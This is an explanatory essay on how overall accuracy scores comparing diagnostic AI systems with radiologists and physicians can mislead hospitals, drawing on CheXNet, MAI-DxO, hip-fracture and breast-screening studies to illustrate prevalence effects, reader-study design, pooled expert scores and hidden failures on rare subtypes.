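# Why overall accuracy comparisons between AI and experts can mislead deployment decisions

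## What does it mean to say that an AI is more accurate than experts?

Diagnostic accuracy is how closely a test's results match patients' true conditions. Researchers measure it for blood tests, scanners, doctors who read medical images and, increasingly, AI systems that read the same images. A typical study gives one set of cases to an AI system and a group of experts, compares their answers with some record of the truth, and reports who scored higher. Hospitals, companies and regulators usually hear the result as headline accuracy, a single overall score on which the AI does better or worse than the experts. That score describes one set of cases under the conditions of one test, but the people deciding whether to use the system want to know what will happen to their own patients once the software reads the scans.

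### The CheXNet claim

In November 2017 Andrew Ng, the head of Stanford University's Machine Learning Group, announced on Twitter that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists". He also asked whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, as Practical Patient Care later recounted. He was referring to CheXNet, a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a single frontal chest X-ray. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues trained it on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports (*CheXNet*, 2017).

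The CheXNet team set aside 420 images for the comparison and asked four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, to mark each one for pneumonia and 13 other conditions. The radiologists had no information about the patients. The team did not use CT scans, laboratory results or later follow-up to establish who had pneumonia. Instead, it treated the other readers' labels as correct. CheXNet's score was its average agreement with each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist's score was their average agreement with the other three and CheXNet.

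The comparison used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both figures are low, largely because the radiologists often disagreed with one another. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so it narrowly excluded zero. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly above the model.

The first version of the paper based the claim on a different score. AuntMinnie's *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?* reports it as an AUC of 0.788 (a measure explained below), with a majority vote of radiologists taken as the truth. In Stanford's own announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, Kubota (2017) explained that "outperformed" meant agreeing with that majority vote more often than the individual radiologists did. Years later, Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing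 radiologists*, an essay otherwise sceptical of benchmark results, omitted this qualification and opened by crediting CheXNet with greater accuracy than "a panel of board-certified radiologists". The 2017 test had compared the model with individual radiologists, and in the paper's first version the panel's majority vote was the standard for judging who was correct.

Similar claims continue to appear. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published in *Science* a test of MAI-DxO, a system that asks for a patient's history and test results step by step before it names a diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described it as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians". MAI-DxO scored 83.2% against the physicians' 36.1% on 304 complex published cases, and 80.3% against 46.8% on emergency department cases, according to ICT&health's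 *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The physicians could use textbooks and online references when they scored 36%. Without them they scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), which adds that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The gap is far wider than CheXNet's, but it is still a difference between two overall scores.

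### The scores and what goes into them

Suppose a reader, human or software, judges whether each of 100 chest X-rays shows pneumonia. Twenty are from patients with pneumonia and 80 are from patients without it. The reader says yes to 16 of the 20 pneumonia cases (true positives) and no to the other 4 (false negatives, or misses). Of the 80 cases without pneumonia, the reader says yes to 8 (false positives, or false alarms) and no to 72 (true negatives). Every score in this section except the AUC is calculated from these four counts.

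Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 88 of 100. Precision is the share of the reader's "diseased" calls that are right, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, here 0.73. It doesn't count true negatives, so two readers with the same F1 can differ considerably in accuracy.

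Prevalence is the share of cases in a population that have the disease, 20% in this example. It ties the other quantities together:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With the numbers above, accuracy is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.88. Accuracy therefore depends on both the reader and the population. Suppose a second reader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. At a prevalence of 20%, the first reader is more accurate, by 88% to 87%. In a clinic where 40% of patients have pneumonia, the second reader is more accurate, by 89% to 86%, even though neither reader's sensitivity or specificity has changed. The order flips at a prevalence of 25%. At very low prevalence, accuracy is almost useless for comparing readers. If 2% of patients have the disease, a program that answers no to every scan is 98% accurate but detects no cases.

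Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, complain that authors often use overall accuracy without a clear interpretation. They want separate measures for screening a general population and for diagnosing individuals in a clinic. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a mathematical treatment of antibody tests, offers a case for accuracy. It treats correct classification as the baseline goal because patients care most that their own result is right. On that view, sensitivity and specificity are only inputs to accuracy, and a test with very high sensitivity can still be wrong half the time when prevalence is low. This is a fair argument for weighting by prevalence, but it assumes that all errors are equally bad.

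These scores also depend on the reference standard, the evidence that a study takes as the truth about a case. Surgery, biopsy and follow-up are strong reference standards, and the opinion of other readers is a weaker one. Suppose a panel labels 20 of the 100 X-rays as pneumonia, but CT scans would have shown that 4 of those 20 patients had only fluid around the lung. A reader who gets every patient right will score 96% against the panel, while a reader who makes the same mistakes as the panel will score 100%.

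Most AI systems produce a score rather than a yes or no answer, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the system calls a case positive. For example, suppose two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy scans score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the operating point at 0.7, the system finds one of the two diseased cases and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it finds both and raises one false alarm. The ROC curve plots this trade-off between misses and false alarms as the operating point moves, with sensitivity on one axis and the false alarm rate on the other.

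The AUC, the area under this curve, summarizes performance across all operating points. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The small example has six pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan, and the diseased scan has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. CheXNet's AUC of 0.788 meant that an X-ray with pneumonia got a higher score than one without it about 79 times in 100.

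A radiologist who answers only yes or no has a single operating point, which appears on the plot as a dot. CheXNet's developers observed that all four radiologists' dots lay below the model's curve, so for each radiologist the model had a setting with the same false alarm rate and a higher sensitivity. But a hospital runs the software at one setting, and the AUC does not measure how the software performs at that setting.

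The same group repeated the comparison a year later with a better reference standard, the majority vote of three chest specialists. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) tested a successor model, CheXNeXt, against nine radiologists. To get an AUC for the radiologists, they had to fit a curve through nine points, one per radiologist, which they acknowledge is not a perfect comparison. On pneumonia, the model scored 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823. The difference was not statistically significant, so the group's famous earlier claim largely failed to hold up on this measure.

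Averaged over all 14 conditions, the model agreed with the specialists on 82.8% of labels, while the board-certified radiologists agreed with them on only 67.5%. But the radiologists were significantly better on three of the conditions. Their AUC for emphysema was 0.911, against the model's 0.704. For hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, it was 0.985 against 0.851, and they also did better on enlarged hearts. The researchers had also picked the 420 images to include at least 50 with the original label for each condition, so the 82.8% reflects a mix of conditions that no clinic sees.

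### How one total can come from very different errors

What happens across conditions can also happen within one of them. A diagnosis usually covers several subtypes, recognisable kinds of case such as a displaced and an undisplaced fracture, and a reader may be good at one and poor at another. Divide all the cases into groups, with the healthy cases as one group and each subtype of the disease as another. Write w for a group's share of all cases and e for the reader's error rate on that group. Then

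overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

and accuracy is one minus this sum. With only two groups, diseased and healthy, it reduces to the prevalence formula above.

In this equation, many different combinations of the n error rates give the same total. A group can change the total by no more than its share of cases. A subtype that makes up 1% of cases can therefore change it by at most one percentage point, even if the reader goes from finding every such case to finding none. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that large subsets can dominate accuracy, sensitivity and AUC, and that serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease.

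In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 9,000 are healthy, 900 show a common mild form of a disease and 100 show a rare dangerous form.

| Group | Scans | Share of cases | Experts' errors | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,000 | 90% | 540 (6%) | 360 (4%) |
| Common mild form | 900 | 9% | 90 (10%) | 45 (5%) |
| Rare dangerous form | 100 | 1% | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| All scans | 10,000 | 100% | 640 (6.4%) | 445 (4.45%) |

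For the experts, the formula gives an error rate of 0.90 × 0.06 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.064, or 93.6% accuracy. For the AI, it gives 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0445, or 95.55% accuracy. The AI also has higher specificity (96% against 94%) and higher sensitivity, finding 915 of the 1,000 diseased cases (91.5%) while the experts find 900 (90%). Its F1, the score behind the CheXNet claim, is higher too, at 0.80 against 0.74. However, the AI misses 40 dangerous cases, while the experts miss 10.

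These scores are all correct. The AI makes fewer errors, and if every error did the same harm, it would be the better choice. But in overall accuracy, a small improvement in a large group can offset a much larger decline in a small one. In this population, lowering the false alarm rate among healthy scans by one percentage point makes up for a 90-point rise in the miss rate on the dangerous form. The AI could miss all 100 dangerous cases and still be more accurate than the experts (94.95% against 93.6%). Sensitivity is a stricter check because it leaves out the healthy scans, but the AI would still score higher on it if it missed as many as 54 dangerous cases.

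AUC has the same problem. The AUC for a disease is an average of the AUCs for its subtypes, weighted by each subtype's share of the diseased cases. With the same nine-to-one mix, a system that scores 0.98 on the mild form and 0.70 on the dangerous one has an overall AUC of 0.952 and ranks just ahead of a system that scores 0.95 on both.

A study can find such a pattern only if it labels the subtypes and has enough cases of each. A test set of 420 images with the mix in the table would contain about four dangerous cases. Missing two of them instead of none would lower a system's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which is well within the noise of a study that size.

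Higher overall accuracy can therefore mislead a deployment decision when the AI does worse on a rare or dangerous subtype. It can also mislead when the experts were tested without resources they normally have, or when the buyer's patients, laboratory or scanners differ from those in the study. The AI and the experts may also make errors on the same cases, so a second reader would catch fewer errors than expected from their separate scores. Overall accuracy also counts every miss equally, although some do far more harm than others.

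## Were the experts tested as they work?

Most claims that an AI beats experts rest on a reader study, a test in which experts and the AI judge the same selected set of cases. The test is much like the software's normal job of taking in a file and returning a score, but it can be very different from the experts' work. A radiologist at work usually knows why the patient came in, can open last year's scan, can ask a colleague, and can order another test when the case is unclear. A reader study may remove all of this, and the researchers then have to combine the experts' answers into one number for the whole group.

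### How the test set and the answer sheet move the score

Reader studies often contain a much higher share of diseased cases than practice does. If one patient in 100 has the condition, 300 ordinary cases will include about three patients with it, too few to estimate sensitivity. Researchers therefore add diseased cases, sometimes until they make up half the set. This changes accuracy directly, because accuracy depends on prevalence, and it may also change how people read. A radiologist has more reason to call a faint line a fracture when she knows that half the films are abnormal than when she expects two abnormal films in a morning. The software's operating point stays fixed, but the experts' sensitivity and specificity in the study may reflect an operating point they don't use at work.

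Withholding the patient's history matters because the same image can call for different answers in different patients. Suppose a hazy patch appears on the X-rays of 30% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. Among patients with a fever and a new cough, perhaps 60% have pneumonia, so a patch means pneumonia 82% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with pneumonia, against 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 without it). Among people who came for a routine check before surgery, perhaps 2% have pneumonia, so a patch means pneumonia only 6% of the time. A radiologist who sees only the films has to give both patients the same answer, although one with the history would say yes for the feverish patient and no for the surgical one.

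Researchers usually defend testing radiologists on the image alone by pointing out that the software sees only the image too. That is a fair way to find out which reads images better, but in a hospital the software would assist or replace a radiologist who also has the patient's history.

The answer sheet can also remove information. Many radiologists' reports amount to "probably a fracture, needs a CT scan", and a reader study has to count that as yes or no. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 films, 20 of them from patients with a fracture:

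| Radiologist's answer | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 2 |
| Possible, needs a CT scan | 6 | 8 |
| No | 2 | 70 |

The radiologist's sensitivity is 60% and specificity 97.5% if the study counts "possible" as no, or 90% and 87.5% if it counts "possible" as yes. In a hospital, the 14 patients would have the CT scan. If the scan were always right, the radiologist's sensitivity would be 90% and specificity 97.5%, which is better than either way of scoring allows. In a real study of hip fractures, described in the next section, the radiologists' score rose when equivocal answers counted as positive.

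### Why the average expert looks worse than the experts

A study with 20 readers produces 20 pairs of sensitivity and specificity. Averaging them into a single pair for the headline makes the experts look worse than they are whenever they work at different operating points.

Take two radiologists, A and B, who are equally good at telling diseased scans from healthy ones, so both lie on the same ROC curve. They differ only in how suspicious a scan must look before they call it positive. A calls only the clear cases, and B calls anything doubtful. (The curve in this example assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve among healthy scans and another of equal width among diseased ones, with the centres two standard deviations apart.)

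| | False alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 5% | 64% |
| Radiologist B | 36% | 95% |
| Average of A and B | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Their shared curve at the same false alarm rate | 20.5% | 88% |
| An AI | 20.5% | 84% |

The AI finds 84% of the disease and the "average radiologist" finds 79.5%, with the same rate of false alarms, so a paper could report that the AI outperforms radiologists. But if A were slightly less strict and B slightly stricter, so that each had a false alarm rate of 20.5%, both would find 88% and beat the AI.

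The average of A's and B's operating points falls below the curve because the curve bows upward. The average lies halfway along the straight line between the two points, and that line runs underneath the curve. The shortfall is larger when the points are further apart, and there would be none if A and B used the same operating point.

In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) argue that averaging experts' sensitivity and specificity systematically underestimates their performance. They recommend fitting a summary ROC curve to the experts' individual results and comparing the AI with that curve. Researchers already use this method to combine the results of separate studies of a diagnostic test.

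The plain average does describe what patients get if a department sends each scan to A or B at random, which is a sensitivity of 79.5% and a false alarm rate of 20.5%. The AI would improve on that. But the department could improve on it even more by getting A and B to agree on when to call a scan positive, so the average is a poor measure of the radiologists' skill.

*Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) compares doctors' predictions of birth defects with those of a deep-learning model. The doctors' combined point falls well below the model's ROC curve. Some of that gap could come from pooling doctors who had different thresholds, and a single pooled point isn't enough to separate this effect from weak judgement.

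### An AI sits a radiology examination

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave a commercial AI a mock version of an exam that UK radiologists must pass before they can practise independently. The AI was Smarturgences, made by the French company Milvue and in clinical use at more than ten European institutions. In the exam's "rapid reporting" part, candidates read 30 X-rays in 35 minutes and need at least 27 right. The researchers used ten mock papers, 300 X-rays in total, and recruited 26 radiologists who had passed the real exam within the previous year.

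As in the real exam, about half the X-rays were abnormal and the candidates had no clinical information. Two consultant radiologists had verified the correct answers, using follow-up images where they existed.

The AI gave no result for 41 of the 300 X-rays. Milvue had not trained it to read skulls, spines or abdomens, among other things. It got 206 of the other 259 right. Shelmerdine and colleagues calculated its accuracy in four ways:

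| How the 41 unread X-rays count | Right answers | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 206 of 259 | 79.5% |
| All answered "normal" (26 were) | 232 of 300 | 77.3% |
| All answered "abnormal" (15 were) | 221 of 300 | 73.7% |
| All marked wrong | 206 of 300 | 68.7% |

The radiologists averaged 84.8% on the X-rays that the AI could read and 85.2% on all 300. When the unread X-rays were left out, the AI scored about 5 points lower than the radiologists and passed two of the ten papers, while the average radiologist passed four. When the unread X-rays were marked wrong, the AI scored more than 16 points lower and passed none.

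How to score the X-rays the AI didn't read depends on what a hospital would do with them. If a radiologist reads them, it makes little sense to mark the AI wrong, but the hospital should then look at the combined result. Based on the study's figures, that result is about 81% for all 300 X-rays, against 85% for radiologists reading everything. The arrangement also relies on the software to identify X-rays it can't read. In one case it failed to do so and reported a collapsed lung on a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen.

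The AI also gives equivocal answers, labelling some findings "doubtful", and the researchers counted these as positive. Counted that way, it found 112 of the 134 abnormal X-rays it could read and raised false alarms on 31 of the 125 normal ones. Counting "doubtful" as negative would have cut the false alarms to 12 and the abnormal X-rays found to 92. A hospital would notice that difference, but the AI's accuracy would have barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.2%.

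The radiologists' sensitivity on the same X-rays was 84.1%, almost identical to the AI's 83.6%, but their specificity was 87.3% and the AI's was 75.2%. This gap looks small in an exam where half the X-rays are abnormal. If the rates carried over to a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the radiologists and the AI would each find about 84 of them, but the radiologists would raise about 114 false alarms and the AI about 223.

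Shelmerdine and colleagues fitted a summary ROC curve for the radiologists, which avoided the pooling problem. Their results also show how much scores on small tests can vary. On one exam paper, the AI ranked first of 27 candidates and got 26 of its 27 readable X-rays right. On another, it scored 58%. A study that used only the first paper would have reported that the AI beat every radiologist.

The radiologists beat the AI overall, but the test conditions didn't all favour them. They had no patient histories, and the mock papers were probably harder than the real exam. However, they had passed that exam recently and may have been better at this kind of test than most of their colleagues.

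### MAI-DxO against physicians working alone

The test on which Microsoft's MAI-DxO scored 83.2% and the physicians scored 36.1% was closer to medical practice in one important way. Both the AI and the physicians started with a summary of two or three sentences and had to ask for everything else. A language model with access to the full case file answered their questions and supplied test results. Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," which was why the team avoided the usual multiple-choice questions.

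*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Science* paper, describes the design in detail. The team used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025 in a series based on teaching conferences. The journal picks such cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the team could not measure false positives. This selection of cases probably puts physicians in general practice at a disadvantage, because they learn to consider common explanations before rare ones, which works well in a clinic but poorly on these cases.

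In the 2025 version, 21 physicians from the US and UK (17 in primary care and four hospital generalists) worked on the 56 most recent cases. The team told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. It set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. They scored 19.9%, and the best of them scored 41%.

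Nori and colleagues give two reasons for the ban. The cases are online, so a search could turn up the answer, and some search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the test would have partly compared one AI with another. These are good reasons, but the ban means that the result describes physicians working from memory. In the *Science* version, access to textbooks and online references cuts the AI's lead from nearly four times the physicians' score to a little over twice, according to figures EconoTimes reported.

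The choice of cases also matters. The *Science* paper includes a set of more typical emergency department cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues say on the benchmark's web page, *SDBench*, that these cases came from de-identified hospital records. The AI's score on them was 1.7 times the physicians', a smaller but still large lead.

Generalists don't solve such cases alone. They refer the patient to a specialist, and neither specialists nor teams took part. Nori and colleagues accept this objection. They call their physician score a "first-order approximation" and say that it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of these cases. They leave open whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. But they argue that the results point to possible gains for clinicians in remote and poorly resourced places, where a specialist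 may not be available.

That is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it narrows the claim. The 36% is relevant to a clinic whose only alternative is one generalist with a textbook, at least for cases this hard. A teaching hospital would need to know how accurate its generalists and specialists are together, which the study did not measure.

MAI-DxO's simulated team of doctors explains little of the gap between it and the physicians, so it is a weaker objection to the comparison. One language model plays five doctors who debate the case, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches costs. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without this panel and 81.9% with it. The panel mainly saved money, cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. The grading doesn't explain the gap either. A language model graded the answers, and physicians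 who checked 112 of its grades disagreed with five, mostly because it had been too strict.

### What a fair comparison can show

Researchers could fix most of these problems by using consecutive patients from an ordinary clinic, giving the readers the history, earlier images and their usual references, and letting them ask for another test. They could also count every case, including those the AI can't read, and compare the AI with the readers' curve. Such a study would give good evidence of whether the AI or the readers make fewer errors on those patients at a stated operating point. If the AI did clearly worse, it would be hard to justify as a replacement for the readers.

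The test compares the AI alone with experts alone, so a win for the AI wouldn't settle how well the two would work together. Many hospitals would show the AI's answer to a doctor, who may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. The two separate scores don't predict how often either will happen. Experts in a study also know that no patient depends on their answers. The radiologists in Shelmerdine and colleagues' study read the X-rays remotely, without supervision, and may have felt less pressure than in a real exam.

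Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will use real patients instead of simulated cases. The patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. It would take a trial in routine care to find out whether patients fare better when their doctors use the system.

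## Can a system that wins overall fail on rare or dangerous cases?

A system can win overall and still fail on rare or dangerous cases, as the hypothetical AI in the first section does. Researchers have found the same kind of weakness in real systems, but they usually had to label the subtypes themselves because most medical data sets have a single label for each diagnosis. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, deep in the lung or near its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues introduced the term "hidden stratification" for when a system does badly on an unlabelled subtype but a good overall score hides this.

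### What makes a subtype weak

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected low prevalence, poor labels, subtle visual features and shortcuts to cause problems, and they looked for each in collections of X-rays.

A neural network can miss rare subtypes because it has few examples to learn from, and subtle ones because each image gives it less to learn from. The team tested both effects on 643 hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, using a model that found 98.1% of them. It found only 91.1% of the fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the total, and 90.0% of the subtle fractures, in which the bone has barely moved. Both drops were statistically significant.

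Subtle fractures were also rare, at 6% of the total, so this result can't show whether subtlety or rarity caused the misses. Rarity alone may not be enough to cause them. Fractures just below the hip joint were even rarer, and the model found 95.7% of them, although there were only 29.

The subtypes a model handles badly are not always rare or dangerous. One model was trained on MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labelled only normal or abnormal. It had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was the most common subtype the researchers labelled and rarely harms anyone when missed. Poor labels caused this weakness. The original labels marked just 60% of the X-rays with the disease as abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. The same model scored 0.98 on metal hardware, which was much rarer but is easy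 to see.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The shortcut was the most worrying of the four. In pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a public copy of CheXNet on the collection its developers had used. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one.

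Drains appeared in 80% of the cases, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and those are the patients who would benefit from an alert. When the model did report a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't. (By the averaging rule in the first section, 0.94 and 0.77 would combine to about 0.91 for this mix, so the paper probably didn't calculate all three AUCs on the same cases.)

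Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, repeated the test at a Munich hospital with 1,476 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 73% with a tube, and 4,782 X-rays without a collapse, 13% with a tube. When they compared untreated collapses with X-rays that showed a tube but no collapse, CheXNet did little better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.59 depending on the size of the collapse. Its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88 when they compared treated collapses with X-rays that showed neither a collapse nor a tube.

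No hospital sees only those extreme combinations, but the same researchers also compared CheXNet with doctors on 563 emergency X-rays without tubes. CheXNet scored 0.719 for collapsed lung, while three trainee radiologists together scored 0.964 and three trainees from other specialties scored 0.837. CheXNet did about as well as the trainee radiologists on suspicious lung nodules (0.851 against 0.839).

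Newer software doesn't have to depend on this shortcut. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of Fujifilm's CXR-AID at a Tokyo hospital, with CT scans as the reference standard. The software found 76 of 114 collapsed lungs. A chest tube was present in 45% of those it found and 42% of those it missed, so the tubes seem to have made no difference.

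CXR-AID was weaker at finding small lung collapses, which are less dangerous and doctors can often leave without a drain. After adjustment for repeat images of the same patient, it found 44.9% of small collapses and 97.4% of large ones. Its overall sensitivity was 61.0%, compared with 65.6% for three specialists, but the specialists found 94.4% of the large collapses. A hospital that looked only at overall sensitivity would think the software was worse than the specialists, even though it did at least as well on the patients most likely to need treatment.

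### A hip-fracture model that beat five radiologists

The most complete published example is a later test of the Adelaide hip-fracture model. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) compared the model with radiologists, tested it at a second hospital and then searched for its failures. They had trained it on 45,786 X-rays of single hips, 4,861 of which showed a fracture.

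The reader study used 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients whose data had not been used in training. Surgery had confirmed more than 90% of the fractures in the pool from which the cases came, so the reference standard was strong. Five radiologists read the X-rays on diagnostic-quality monitors, knowing only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray.

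The model's AUC was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.988 to 0.999), compared with 0.969 (0.960 to 0.978) for the radiologists, whose AUC came from a summary ROC curve. At its preset operating point, the model missed 9 fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No doctor in the study did better on either measure.

Part of this lead depends on how the study scored uncertainty. The radiologists could answer "definitely fracture" or "no fracture", or choose one of two equivocal options to request more imaging. Only "definitely fracture" counted as positive, which was reasonable because the team wanted to know whether the model could spare patients another scan. When equivocal fracture answers also counted as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (0.958 to 1.000), an interval that includes the model's score.

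Before the analysis, a radiologist had listed the fracture subtypes that matter in practice and labelled the cases. By how far the bone had moved, the results were:

| Displacement | Fractures | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The radiologists outperformed the model only on subtle fractures, which are also the ones doctors most need help with. This is weak evidence that radiologists are better on subtle fractures, because there were only nine cases and the table shows the radiologists doing worse on severe fractures than on subtle ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The subgroup scores are probably too unstable to rank the radiologists and the model. There is better evidence that the model is weaker on subtle fractures than on others,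 because the 2019 analysis found the same thing with 38 subtle fractures.

The team then audited the model's errors. A radiologist checked every error for patterns and repeatedly found abnormal bones, which nobody had listed as a subtype in advance. The team went back through all 400 cases and found six with severe hip deformities or Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of the bone. The model was wrong on three of these six, compared with 2.5% of all cases.

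The audit also found that the model missed a fracture in which the bone had moved so far that a person would be unlikely to overlook it. Maps of which parts of the image most influenced the model showed that it tended to focus on the inner edge of the bone, where radiologists also look for a break in a smooth curve. In this case the broken pieces happened to form a plausible curve. The researchers say this may explain the error, but that one case can't establish it.

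At Stanford, the model was tested on 40 hips with fractures and 41 without. Its AUC was 0.980, not significantly lower than in Adelaide. But at the preset operating point, its sensitivity fell from 95.5% in Adelaide to 75.0%, so it missed 10 of the 40 fractures. With only 40 fractures, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%, but even 87% is well below the Adelaide result.

The AUC stayed high because fractures at Stanford still scored higher than healthy hips, but many of the fractures scored below the operating threshold of 0.62. The team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back to 97.4%, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They concluded that the original threshold would make the system "clinically unusable" there. They chose the new threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to set one.

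The team excluded hips with metal implants from all of these figures, which removed 18,981 of 69,344 hips in Adelaide (27%) and 65 of 146 at Stanford (45%). The system can recognise such hips and set them aside, but someone still has to read them.

### How many cases a rare subtype needs

Three errors in six cases is an error rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. If the true rate were 12%, about one in 40 samples of six cases would still contain three or more errors, and if it were 88%, about one in 40 would contain three or fewer.

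Even so, the result is unlikely to be pure chance. At an error rate of 2.5%, the probability of three or more errors in six given cases is about 3 in 10,000. But that calculation assumes that someone chose the six cases before seeing the errors, and here the radiologist found the group by looking at the errors. There are so many ways to group 400 X-rays that some group will nearly always look bad. Abnormal bone is a believable cause of the errors, but confirming it would take new cases.

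Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that readers may reasonably doubt the statistical reliability of an audit based on small groups and one person's judgement. They reply that an audit looks for possible failures and does not try to estimate rates. This is a good answer for the abnormal bones, since a hospital that knows about the problem can have a radiologist check those patients whatever the exact rate is. It is a weaker answer when an audit finds nothing wrong with a rare subtype, because the audit may have had too few cases to reveal a failure.

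Showing that a subtype is safe takes far more cases than raising a suspicion about it. Suppose a system misses a share p of some subtype. The chance that it gets through n cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a system finds all of 300 cases, a miss rate above 1% becomes implausible by the usual standard. Smaller numbers rule out much less:

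| Cases tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 1% limit from 300 to about 470. All of these cases must belong to the subtype, so adding thousands of ordinary cases doesn't help. Subtle fractures made up about 5% or 6% of the Adelaide fractures, so collecting 300 subtle ones would take between 5,000 and 7,000 fractures. The hospital's records from 2005 to 2015 supplied about 5,500 for the whole project, and most of those went into training.

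Large screening studies have the same problem. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,000 British women to test Google's AI in place of the second of two human readers. They divided the women and their cancers into 29 subgroups, and 25 of these had fewer than 300 positive cases. They also excluded 4,354 women, partly because the AI was not meant for breasts with implants or for examinations without the standard four images.

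*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, ran the program Transpara alongside two radiologists on the mammograms of 15,356 women, and together they found 115 cancers. Transpara flagged 88.7% of these and the average radiologist about 76%. Its lead was larger on lobular cancers, where it found 13 of 14 and the average radiologist found 7. But it did worse on triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, finding 8 of 12 while the average radiologist found 10.

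This could be an example of hidden stratification, with a clear win overall and a loss on a dangerous subtype. It could also be noise, because the confidence interval for the triple-negative result runs from a 14-point lead for Transpara to a 47-point lead for the radiologists. The study's overall result is statistically solid, but it can't show which explanation is right.

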